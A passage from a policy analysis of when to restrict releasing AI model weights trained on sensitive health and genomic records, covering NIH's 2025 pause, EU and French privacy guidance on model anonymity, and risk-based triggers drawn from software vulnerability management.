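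NIH made no exception for models that pose little risk. A model trained on 100,000 genomes with strong differential privacy falls under the same rule as an overfitted model trained on 200. Yet anyone can download most of NIH's tables of allele frequencies. Such a table is a crude generative model, because drawing each letter at random at its published frequency produces a synthetic (though unrealistic) genome. Large neural networks deserve more caution than tables because they can store long sequences, as the experiments with Evo showed. That is a reason to test how much a model has stored, but NIH's rule does not take such tests into account.

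### The evidence behind the pause

NIH published its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) on 30 May, two months after it imposed the restriction. In it, NIH described the restriction as a temporary pause and asked the public how serious the risk of leakage was, which privacy technologies could reduce it, and what else might help. Replies were due by 16 July.

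NIH's request lists five research papers as examples. Judging by their titles, three are about language models and two are about privacy techniques in medicine. One of the language model papers reports extracting training data from models in commercial use. NIH didn't mention any case of someone recovering a participant's data from a genomic model, in research or outside it.

In one respect, NIH had weaker evidence in 2025 than in 2008. Homer and colleagues had tested their method on human DNA and measured the kind of frequencies that NIH was publishing. In 2025, NIH was mainly extrapolating from text models to genome models. Later experiments have partly justified its concern. Evo memorised planted DNA, but Mao and colleagues recovered very little from Evo 2.

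Pausing was still reasonable, as in 2008, because NIH can reverse a pause but not a release. The case for waiting is even stronger for models, because nobody can calculate in advance how exposed they are to inference attacks.

### How the pause is supposed to end

The pause lasts until NIH issues guidance on the responsible use and sharing of generative models. NIH set no deadline for this guidance and didn't describe what evidence would allow sharing to resume. If NIH never issues the guidance, the pause continues, even if nobody there still thinks it is needed.

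NIH has posted the replies to its request in *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*. By August 2026, more than 16 months after the pause began, the original notice's list of related announcements included the request but no guidance.

The draft policy of December 2025 didn't fill the gap either, though NIH proposed terms for a related technology, imputation servers. These use a panel of real genomes to fill in missing parts of a user's genetic data. Approved users could run one if they protected the panel against known attacks, they met NIH's security standards, and a federal agency funded or operated the server. Outsiders would get answers without ever holding the panel, which is a form of hosted access. NIH could offer similar terms for generative models without waiting for a defence that makes weights safe to publish.

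In its comments on that draft, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. At a minimum, approved researchers other than a model's creators would need a place to run the model. NIH could provide one by storing models alongside their training data.

### When a model is anonymous under EU law

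The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about someone who is identified or could be, but not to anonymous information. A developer who trained a model on people's records therefore needs to know whether the weights still contain personal data.

In September 2024 the Irish privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Three months later, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board answered no, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. Some models, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous at all.

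For other models, the board set two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and time an attacker would need, other information the attacker could get, and current and developing technology.

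A model can fail this test even if nobody has exploited an attack. The board cited research papers, including the study by Shokri and colleagues, to support its reasoning. The test depends on whether an attack is realistic for the model in question, so a demonstration on a very different model would count for less.

Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning every person whose data the developer used. This is the right standard because Knolle and colleagues found that the risk varies greatly between patients. It prevents a hospital from relying on a low average risk.

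### Why open weights face the hardest test

The EDPB expects regulators to treat public models differently from internal ones. An unknown number of people can attack a public model with an unknown range of methods, whereas only employees can use an internal one. A regulator may therefore demand more testing before a developer publishes a model's weights than before a hospital runs the same model on its own computers.

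Developers can't rely on output filters either. The board notes that such measures may make it harder to obtain personal data through queries without affecting direct extraction from the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove a filter that runs separately from the model. For open weights, developers need defences that change what the model learns, such as selecting data carefully, preventing overfitting and training with differential privacy.

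The developer has to prove that the model is anonymous. Regulators should look at the model's design, its documentation and any attack tests, which could cover membership inference, attribute inference and several ways of reconstructing training data. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that effective measures were in place, it can conclude that the developer has failed its legal duty to demonstrate compliance. Under NIH's pause, by contrast, no test result would allow a researcher to share a model.

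No single item on the board's list of evidence is decisive, and regulators can accept other methods that protect people equally well. The board adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried, so it is hard for a developer to know when it has done enough.

The board never gives a number for "insignificant", which is the largest gap. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 patients and finds that a strong attack identifies 0.5% of them, or 500 patients, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the attacker tests the same number of similar people who weren't in the training data, it wrongly flags about 100 of them, so 83% of its flags are correct. The developer could fairly call this attack weak because it misses 99.5% of patients, but a regulator could just as fairly conclude that the risk to the 500 it identifies is significant.

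Even with differential privacy, regulators would have to decide whether to judge a model by the theoretical limit on how well attacks can succeed or by the weaker results of real attacks. They could help by publishing the error rates they would accept for different kinds of data.

### What happens if a model isn't anonymous

A developer can still release a model that fails the test, but the GDPR then applies, so the developer needs a legal basis for processing the data, such as a legitimate interest that people's rights don't outweigh. When regulators weigh these interests, they consider the nature of the data and the possible consequences for people, so they can treat a model trained on public web pages more leniently than one trained on psychiatric records.

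EU regulators first decide whether an attacker could realistically obtain personal data, and then how much that would matter. NIH's 2018 rule for summary statistics combined the two questions, and its criteria for sensitive studies mainly addressed the second.

People who download weights can acquire duties too. If a model contains personal data, regulators should consider whether an organisation deploying it checked that the developer had trained it lawfully. A small company that downloads an open model may have no way to check this unless the developer has published its data sources.

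The EDPB thinks that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier violation shouldn't affect the model's later use. This rewards developers for removing personal data. It could also encourage them to break the rules first and anonymise the model afterwards, although regulators can still punish the original violation.

### France's procedure for testing models

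France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, has turned the board's test into a procedure. It finalised its recommendations in July 2025 (CNIL, 2025), and *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (CNIL, 2026) sets out the method. Anyone who trains a model on personal data has to analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model, which in most cases requires testing it with attacks.

The developer starts by looking for signs that the model may have memorised people's data. They include:

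- names, faces, exact birth dates or other identifying details in the training data
- rare or duplicated records
- many parameters for the amount of data, or signs of overfitting
- training or fine-tuning on personal data without a formal privacy guarantee
- an ability to generate content similar to the training data
- successful attacks on the same type of model in a comparable setting, as reported by researchers or journalists

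One sign can be enough to require a test, while the absence of all of them never rules one out.

The last item on the list can require other developers to test their own models after researchers demonstrate an attack, even if nobody has misused it. Testing is far less burdensome than withholding every model of that type.

The sign about parameters explains why fine-tuned medical models deserve attention. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with 1 billion parameters can store roughly 450 megabytes. If a clinic fine-tunes it on 5,000 notes of 5 kilobytes each, the notes take up only 25 megabytes. The model also has to store what it learned earlier, and it may not memorise the notes, but it has enough capacity to do so.

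The CNIL's examples show that sensitive information can leak from models that never generate text. One model predicts the risk of lung cancer from air pollution and patients' medical histories and habits. The data includes few people from certain areas, so an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether those people have cancer. Another model recognises household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance, the model may be much more confident about those homes, which would reveal that they were in the data. Both developers have to run attack tests.

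### Simple attacks first

The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. If an easy attack succeeds, the developer can either stop testing and assume that an attacker could extract every type of training data just as easily, or keep testing to find out which data is actually exposed.

In the CNIL's example, a hospital takes a language model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports that don't directly name patients. Simple queries to the model then extract personal data that was in the public text. If the hospital stops testing at this point, it has to protect the model as though the medical reports were equally easy to extract. If further tests showed that only the public text leaks, the hospital could use lighter safeguards.

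This gives the hospital a reason to pay for better tests, since a good result reduces its obligations. But it also means a large developer can afford to show its model is safe while a small clinic can't.

The CNIL is trying to lower the cost of privacy testing. Its *PANAME* describes an 18-month project with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners to build an at least partly open-source software library for testing models' privacy. Shared tools would also make results easier to compare, because two hospitals that use the same attack and settings can be held to the same standard. The tools would still need updating as attackers improve.

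### Hosted models have a way out that open weights don't

Under the CNIL's guidance, a developer whose model fails the test can still place it inside a system that blocks attacks, for example by limiting access or changing the outputs. If tests show that people can't realistically get personal data through the system, its use may fall outside the GDPR even though the model itself isn't anonymous (CNIL, 2025).

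This works only if users have no realistic way to access the model directly or recover it, and the developer runs attack tests in every case. An open-weight release can't meet the first condition, so developers who want to publish weights must either make the model itself anonymous or comply with the GDPR as holders of personal data.

The CNIL accepts that legal terms limiting access can supplement anonymisation but not replace it. A developer therefore can't anonymise weights that leak personal data by adding a licence that forbids attacks. This supports Barrett's criticism of NIH's proposed click-through agreement.

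### When a test later turns out to be wrong

The CNIL advises developers to recheck regularly whether their models are anonymous, because extraction methods improve. If someone extracts personal data from a model previously thought anonymous, the developer must try to prevent further exploitation and consider whether anyone has already used the weakness. The developer may also have to report a data breach to the CNIL within 72 hours and, if the risk is high, warn the people affected. In serious cases, the CNIL can order the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

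A developer may escape liability if its original analysis was thorough, it could not have foreseen the new attack, and it responds properly. This is fair because nobody can fully calculate the risk. Cautious developers would never release anything if they were liable for every future discovery, but they still need a reason to look for new attacks, which they would lose if passing a single test protected them forever.

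All these remedies work much better for hosted models than for weights people have already downloaded. For open weights, regular checks mostly help with decisions about the next release.

CNIL (2025) also summarises scenarios from its public consultation in which people misuse a leaky model. In one, an employer uses a model to look for job applicants' criminal records. In another, a fraudster who already has customers' email addresses extracts their purchase histories from a customer-service model and uses them to write convincing phishing messages. The motives are plausible, but the scenarios don't add evidence that anyone has done this.

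In July 2025 the CNIL promised more recommendations by the end of the year on open-source AI and on models that aren't anonymous. In the January 2026 version of its method, it still described the guidance on non-anonymous models as forthcoming. French developers therefore had guidance on how to test a model, but not yet on exactly what to do if it failed.

### The EU's new draft guidelines

The EDPB's opinion directs regulators to the latest European guidance on anonymity. In July 2026 the board adopted draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* to update the 2014 guidance, and it accepted comments until 30 October.

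Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) describes three criteria for treating a dataset as anonymous. No combination of details should be unique to one person, nobody should be able to link a record with high likelihood to the same person's record elsewhere, and the data shouldn't support specific and meaningful conclusions about an individual. A dataset that fails one of these criteria needs further analysis but could still be anonymous.

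The last criterion would be awkward to apply to a model. A good diagnostic model helps doctors draw conclusions about any patient whose scan they give it, including patients who weren't in the training data. If regulators counted these conclusions as failures, the most useful medical models would do worst. The 2024 opinion avoids this problem by focusing on people whose data was used to train the model, and regulators should keep to that approach.

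Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each could realistically do with it. Organisations can assess each relevant party's capabilities or take a simpler, stricter approach and ask whether anyone could identify people. The stricter approach suits open weights better because the developer can't know who will download them.

The board also warns that legal bans offer little protection against criminals and that contractual restrictions aren't equivalent to legal ones. Identification may count as reasonably likely if specialist services that can do it are readily available. A developer therefore can't assume an attack is unrealistic just because most people lack the skill for it.

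*Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, adds that organisations should reassess anonymised data periodically because AI and identification methods keep improving. Neither this advice nor the CNIL's sets a fixed interval.

The legal definition of personal data, on which these rules depend, may also change. The European Commission has proposed revising it to match a recent court ruling. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor expressed clear unease about the proposal in February 2026. A narrower definition could take some models outside the GDPR without making them harder to attack.

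### Checking models before they leave

Some data holders inspect models themselves. In the UK, many researchers analyse health records inside trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where staff check whatever a researcher wants to take out. Staff had long-standing rules for tables and graphs but much less experience with trained models. In 2022 the GRAIMATTER project recommended ways to assess a model's privacy risk before it leaves the environment, including simulated attacks. A later project, SACRO, developed software to help staff check research outputs, including tools for attacking models.

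Staff can reject some models without running an attack on them. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, makes predictions by comparing a new patient with stored training records, so exporting the model also exports those records.

A research environment is a good place to test a model because it holds the training records and can set aside similar ones for comparison. Its staff can also block a model that leaks training data before any copy leaves, whereas a regulator may not see an open-weight model until thousands of people have downloaded it. But staff who know how to check a table for disclosure risk may not know how to assess a neural network.

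PhysioNet, a medical data archive managed by researchers at MIT, has a simpler rule for models trained on its restricted hospital records. It tells users to treat these models as sensitive and to share them through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original data. The rule doesn't require a privacy test, and other approved researchers can still study the models. It is a better interim rule than NIH's because it prevents public release without making teams discard their work.

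Keeping a model in a secure environment doesn't settle every objection. Researchers trained Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future health, on de-identified NHS records of about 57 million people in England and kept it inside NHS England's secure environment. In 2025 NHS England paused the project after doctors' organisations objected to the use of GP records that practices had supplied for Covid-19 research. The dispute was about permission to use the records, so even a perfect result on a membership inference test would not have resolved it.

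### How the rules compare

| | What triggers control | Who has to prove what | Privacy test required? | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH's 2025 pause | Training a generative model on controlled-access genomic data | Nobody; test results make no difference | No | None; lasts until NIH issues guidance |
| EDPB opinion | A more than insignificant chance of obtaining personal data from the model | The developer has to show the model is anonymous | Not strictly, but regulators should consider tests | None |
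| CNIL guidance | The same test | The developer, with documents ready for inspection | In most cases | Regular checks, at no set interval |
| UK research environments, as GRAIMATTER recommends | A request to take a model out | The researcher supplies information and staff decide | Depends on the model's risk | None; staff check before export |
| PhysioNet | Training on restricted records | Nobody; the model stays under the data's terms | No | None |

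Suppose a team trains a generative model on 50,000 controlled-access genomes with strong differential privacy, and the best available attacks do no better than guessing. NIH would not let the team publish the weights. A European team that did the same with European data could argue that its model was anonymous. If the regulator agreed, the GDPR would not prevent publication.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on scans from 800 patients with a rare disease. NIH's notice doesn't cover it, because the model isn't generative and the data isn't genomic. In France, the hospital could have to run an attack test just because the records are rare. If the test identified even a small number of patients reliably, the hospital would have to treat the weights as personal data or offer the model only through a protected system.

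## What evidence should trigger a restriction on releasing weights?

NIH and the EU's privacy regulators can hold back a model even if no one is known to have been harmed. In the wider debate about open weights, many researchers and officials want firmer evidence before a government intervenes, while others reply that the evidence may come too late to act on. That debate has mostly been about people misusing a model's capabilities, for example to write scam emails, and only some of the arguments apply to a model that leaks its training data.

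### The case for waiting

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases its approach on marginal risk, the extra risk society faces because a model's weights are open, compared with closed models or existing technology. If an open model can describe a dangerous virus but Wikipedia already does, the model's marginal risk is close to zero.

They propose assessing a risk in six steps:

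1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its steps for assessing risk and found six incomplete. It stresses that the gaps don't make those studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. Its preliminary analysis found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws and a considerable one from fake sexual images of real people, which had already hurt victims. Several of its 25 authors worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the finding about sexual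 images suggests that they did not design the test to clear every model.

Marginal risk is also a useful idea for leaks, but for private records the comparison should be with a hosted version of the same model and with any other place where an attacker could get the same facts. Other developers' models matter when the concern is a capability such as writing scam emails, because withholding one model achieves little if a scammer can download a similar one. But a similar model from another developer doesn't contain records of the same clinic's patients. The marginal risk is close to zero for text from a public web page and can be close to the whole risk for a psychiatric note.

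Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework can't settle a release decision by itself. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and covers only risks that someone has already thought of.

In the same year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, considered whether the government should restrict the weights of powerful models. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares restricting weights, monitoring the risks and simply promoting openness, and recommends monitoring. According to NTIA's *Recommendations*, there wasn't enough evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be.

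NTIA wanted the government to keep a list of possible risks, each with warning signs, a threshold for each sign and a set of responses. NIH, by contrast, restricted access in 2008 and 2025 without saying what evidence would change its decision. NTIA also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Officials would need to act within that time because restrictions work best before an open model has the ability.

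NTIA acknowledged that the plan has a weakness, because evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after someone has built a model with the dangerous ability. The runway helps if a closed model develops that ability first. It doesn't help with leaks, because attacking a closed model trained on other people's records can show only that a type of attack works, not whether a hospital's model exposes its patients. For leaks, the best early warning is an attack that the developer runs on its own model before release.

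### The cost of waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies choose which problems to disclose, and researchers study easily measured harms more than others. A good record can also mislead people. Engineers discounted warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, partly because it had already flown nine successful missions.

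The point about measurement is especially strong for inference attacks, because a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that private snooping is rare. Regulators who waited for a documented victim would be relying on the kind of evidence these attacks are least likely to produce.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. They point out that a prominent 2024 proposal for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had industry ties that they didn't disclose in it. Those ties are a good reason to want disclosure, but they don't show that the proposal was mistaken, since requiring strong evidence for drastic measures is sensible whoever recommends it.

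Casper and colleagues partly accept that standard. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They think poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing information. Their 15 proposals include registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

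On this view, a government needs good evidence to ban publishing weights, but not to require that the model be attacked and the results reported. NTIA's position is similar, since it also wanted the government to encourage audits and, where appropriate, compel them. In practice, the two positions differ mainly on whether testing should be compulsory before there is a clear sign of danger. Casper and colleagues consider the burden small, which is probably true for the large developers they have in mind, but not for a small clinic.

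The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting on too little carries its own risks, as One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises it. The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), does not try to resolve the dilemma for governments. It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

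### Where the argument stood in 2026

Marginal risk was still the usual standard in late 2026, though few people applied it properly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools. It recommends the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

US policy favoured openness. In August, the White House showed companies a plan for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt open models. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, it covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills, though the government might review open models later if their abilities jumped. The plan was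 still unpublished in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders couldn't check whether it contained thresholds like those NTIA had recommended. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Those who worry about waiting could argue that governments have less and less time to act. By November 2025, open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If a government waits until a danger appears in a closed model, it may have only months to gather evidence, consult people and write a rule before open models pose the same danger.

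These triggers would all miss the models most likely to leak something harmful. A small model fine-tuned on psychiatric notes will never surpass the best closed models or have advanced hacking skills. A rule about leaks has to be based on the training data and the results of attacks, as the CNIL's procedure is.

### A two-year decision

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worth its cost. Suppose a release would bring a benefit of *B* a year for two years. There is a probability *p* that an attack on the model becomes practical in the second year and causes a loss of *L*. A developer who releases now can expect

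2*B* − *pL*

A developer who waits a year finds out whether the attack has become practical. If it has, the developer never releases the model and gains nothing. If it hasn't, the developer releases the model and gets one year of benefit. Waiting is therefore worth

(1 − *p*)*B*

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *B* is 1 and *L* is 15. Releasing now is worth 2 − 1.5, or 0.5, while waiting is worth 0.9. A developer who only asked whether the benefits outweigh the expected harm would release now, even though waiting is worth more.

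Comparing the two formulas, releasing now is better only if

*pL* < (1 + *p*)*B*

If the chance of a practical attack is 10%, releasing the weights now is the best option only when the loss from an attack would be less than 11 times the yearly benefit of release. If the loss would be between 11 and 20 times the benefit, releasing now is better than never releasing but worse than waiting. Above 20 times, releasing now is worse than both.

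The answer changes if the developer can withdraw the model. Suppose that withdrawing it after an attack would prevent 80% of the loss, leaving a loss of 3. The developer gets the first year's benefit and has a 90% chance of getting the second year's. Releasing first is then worth 1 + 0.9 − 0.3, or 1.6, compared with 0.9 for waiting. In this example, withdrawal has to prevent at least a third of the loss for releasing first to be as good as waiting.

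The developer could also host the model instead of releasing its weights immediately. Suppose a hosted model delivers half the benefit of an open one and the host can keep it safe. The developer hosts the model for a year, then publishes the weights if the attack hasn't become practical and keeps hosting if it has.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 0.5 |
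| Wait a year, then release if the attack isn't practical | 0.9 |
| Host for a year, then release if the attack isn't practical | 1.45 |
| Release now and withdraw if necessary, preventing 80% of the loss | 1.6 |

Hosting a model does nearly as well as releasing weights that the developer could later withdraw. The figure for hosting is too high if people can attack the model through its answers, and too low if hosting serves most users as well as the weights would.

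Waiting is useful only if the developer learns something. Suppose the developer spends the year testing the model, and the tests would reveal a practical attack, if one exists, with probability *q* and never raise a false alarm. If the tests miss an attack, the developer releases the model in the second year, for a net loss of 14. Waiting is then worth 0.9 − 1.4(1 − *q*), which beats releasing now only if *q* is above about 71%. A pause without good tests would fall below that threshold, and the terms of NIH's 2025 pause did not require anyone to test a model.

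The example also leaves out the possibility that an attack becomes practical in year five, long after a one-year wait has ended. And it subtracts patients' losses from users' gains as if patients and users were the same people. A software company may get most of *B* while 800 patients bear all of *L*, so a positive total doesn't show that the patients should accept the risk.

### Weights, tables and withdrawal

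Publishing weights is much like the example without withdrawal. Kapoor and colleagues call it irreversible. A developer can ask the sites that distribute a model to stop, which prevents some new downloads, but it can't revoke existing copies or stop people from sharing them directly. Someone who wants to attack the privacy of patients in a model's training data has good reason to keep a copy, and others would learn which model to look for if the developer announced that it was withdrawing the model over a privacy flaw.

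Developers have much more control over hosted models than over released weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time and switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. It could not have done this with weights that people had already downloaded. Switching off a hosted model stops people from trying new attacks on it, though it doesn't erase the answers the model has already given.

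Tables of genomic statistics fall in between. NIH could restrict access to its own files, but not to copies that others had kept or re-posted. The example would require the closure to have prevented a third of the potential harm. Whether it did depends on whether most attackers would have bothered to look for an old copy, which nobody measured.

A publisher also learns less by waiting to release a table than by waiting to release weights. Visscher and Hill's formula gives a good estimate of a table's exposure on the day of release, so NIH had little reason to wait a year before deciding about a study of 100,000 people. A model's exposure is much less certain. The value of learning more and the difficulty of withdrawing weights are both reasons to be slower to publish a model trained on sensitive records than a table computed from them.

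### What software security does differently

Software companies face a similar problem on a much larger scale. Researchers publish far more flaws than anyone can repair at once, and attackers use only a small share of them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. runZero's *KEVology* explains that CISA needs evidence that someone has exploited a flaw before adding it, and that code demonstrating an attack isn't enough. From November 2021, federal agencies usually had 14 days to repair a newer flaw after it entered the catalogue, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

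The share of flaws with known exploitation is very small:

| Period | Flaws published | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 48,000 | About 700, or 1.5% |
| 2026, to late November | More than 100,000 | 324 added to CISA's catalogue, or about 0.3% |
| Microsoft's October 2026 updates | 1,415 | 1, or 0.07% |

The 2025 figures come from an article by Roytman of Empirical Security, reposted on longform.social. *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*, which uses another company's data, puts the share for that year at 1%. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports the number of flaws published in 2026, and *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) counts that year's additions to the catalogue. The Microsoft figures come from *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

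These rows aren't fully comparable. CISA's additions include flaws from earlier years and only those that matter to the US government, and attackers have had little time to use the newest ones. Hinton reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year as AI models searched old code, while additions to CISA's catalogue rose 37%. The exploited share fell even though the number of exploited flaws grew.

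Roytman's figures also include fewer than 3,000 flaws with public exploit code, which are roughly equivalent to demonstrated inference attacks. Most of these flaws probably still had no recorded exploitation. This supports the view that a demonstration alone is a poor reason to restrict a release.

Exploitation works as a trigger for action in software for reasons that don't apply to model weights. Attacks on servers, unlike those on downloaded models, often leave traces that the victim can report. Software companies can also issue a patch after the first known attack. The patch comes too late for the first victims, but it makes everyone who installs it safer, so acting at that point still protects most people.

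Once a model's weights are released, a patch cannot protect the people in its training data. The owner of a vulnerable server wants to repair it, but the person holding a copy of a leaky model may be the attacker, and the patient at risk has no control over that copy. By the time the first victim comes forward, everyone else in the training data is equally exposed and the developer can protect none of them. Even when owners want to patch, they are slow to do it. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports that organisations fully repaired only about a quarter of the exploited flaws found on their systems.

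Restricting weights unnecessarily can also do more harm than installing an unnecessary patch, which usually takes a few hours. Withholding a useful medical model can delay research for years. A regulator should therefore want more evidence than a published attack before restricting weights, though it shouldn't insist on proof that the attack has harmed someone.

CISA no longer relies on exploitation alone. In June 2026 it issued a directive that bases repair deadlines on four factors: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and how much control a successful attacker gains (CISA, 2026). According to Tenable, agencies may have only three days to repair a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, if the system is publicly exposed and an attacker could automate the attack and take total control. If none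 of the four factors raises the risk, they can leave the flaw until the next major upgrade.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the directive's guidance doesn't address flaws for which no patch is available. Flaws in released weights usually can't be patched, so the equivalent questions have to be asked before release.

### When to restrict without a known victim

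Four questions would cover most of what a regulator or data holder needs to know about a model:

- Can a strong attack on this particular model reliably identify some of the people in its training data, or recover their private records?
- Would a correct result reveal something that could seriously harm them?
- Could someone with a motive realistically get what the attack requires?
- Does the developer lack a tested defence that would stop the attack without making the model useless?

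If the answer to all four questions is yes, the developer should not publish the weights, even if nobody has exploited such an attack. It could instead host the model or share it with approved researchers under controlled access. If the answer to any of them is clearly no, a lighter response is usually enough.

Attack strength has to be measured on the model that the developer wants to release. Jebreel and Sánchez showed how much an attack can weaken when developers prevent overfitting, so success against someone else's model should lead to a test, not a restriction. The test should look for the people most exposed to the attack. One possible cut-off for a restriction is a true-positive rate at least ten times the false-positive rate for some group of patients. At that ratio, a positive result would raise an attacker's suspicion about a patient from 50% to about 91%. A regulator could reasonably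 choose a stricter or looser cut-off, but it should publish the one it chooses.

How sensitive the data is depends on what an attacker would learn, which may be more than the records seem to contain. For example, if a set of ordinary chest scans all came from an HIV clinic, learning that a person's scan is in the set would reveal that the person had been to the clinic.

When the attacker's prerequisites make an attack seem less worrying, they should carry less weight than the other factors, because attacks can get easier after the release and exposing a diagnosis can still harm someone years later. A developer could rely on a prerequisite that is likely to last, such as the attacker needing a complete hospital record that would already tell them everything the model could. The developer shouldn't rely on the attack being difficult to program.

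If there is a good defence, the developer should use it and test the model again. The developer should restrict the weights only if the defence fails or would destroy the model's usefulness. A hospital that can stop a leak by retraining with less overfitting does not need to withhold the improved model.

Here is how the questions might apply to some invented models:

| Model | Result of the strongest attack | What the attacker needs | Response |
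|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on public web pages | Recovers some widely copied text | The weights | Publish, after removing duplicates |
| Chatbot fine-tuned on 5,000 psychiatric notes | Completes some notes from their opening lines | The weights and a guess at the opening | Withhold the weights |
| Classifier trained on scans from 800 people with a rare disease | Finds 20% of them at 1% false positives | The person's scan and a set of similar ones | Host it or use controlled access |
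| The same classifier, retrained with less overfitting | Finds nobody reliably | The same | Publish |
| Model of 50,000 genomes with strong differential privacy for each person | No better than guessing | The person's genome | Publish |

The psychiatric chatbot is the clearest case for restriction, because an attacker would need very little to learn a great deal. The rare-disease classifier is a harder case, because a stranger would not have both the scans and a motive, though an employee of another hospital might. It should still be restricted, because a positive result would raise a 50% suspicion to about 95%, and controlled access would let most of the researchers who need the model keep using it.

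A model that predicts diagnoses from partial health records, like the one Tonekaboni and colleagues studied, is harder still to judge, because it may be inferring hidden conditions without having memorised anyone's record. If it predicts equally well for patients who weren't in the training data, withholding it would not protect the patients it was trained on. The developer should compare its performance on the two groups before deciding whether to release the weights.

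If nobody has tested a model that was trained on sensitive records, the two-year example suggests delaying its release, but only for as long as a good test takes. Casper and colleagues' distinction is most useful here, because a short delay for compulsory testing is a process rule and needs much less evidence than an indefinite ban. A regulator or research funder may have to give a small clinic the software and computing power for the test, or the delay will become a ban in practice.

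This approach is also closer to Kapoor and colleagues' position than it may seem. They ask for evidence that open weights add to the risk, and such evidence can exist before anyone has been harmed. If a hospital shows that an attacker with the weights could identify 160 of its 800 patients, and that a hosted version returning only a diagnosis would protect nearly all of them, it has measured the marginal risk of publishing the weights.

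Supporters of open models could object that anxious institutions would answer yes to every question. Regulators can best guard against that by trying the questions on existing models before making them a rule. When CISA analysed its own system at one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day category and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to Tenable. A regulator could similarly apply the four questions to a sample of published medical models. If the answers would have blocked half of those models, the cut-offs are probably too strict, unless the attacks really do expose patients in half of them.

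## What should lift a restriction once it is in place?

A data holder that withholds a table or a model can no longer see whether anyone would have misused it. After ten years without misuse, supporters of the restriction can argue that it worked, and opponents can argue that there was never any danger. The lack of misuse fits both views equally well, so it can't help people decide whether to end the restriction.

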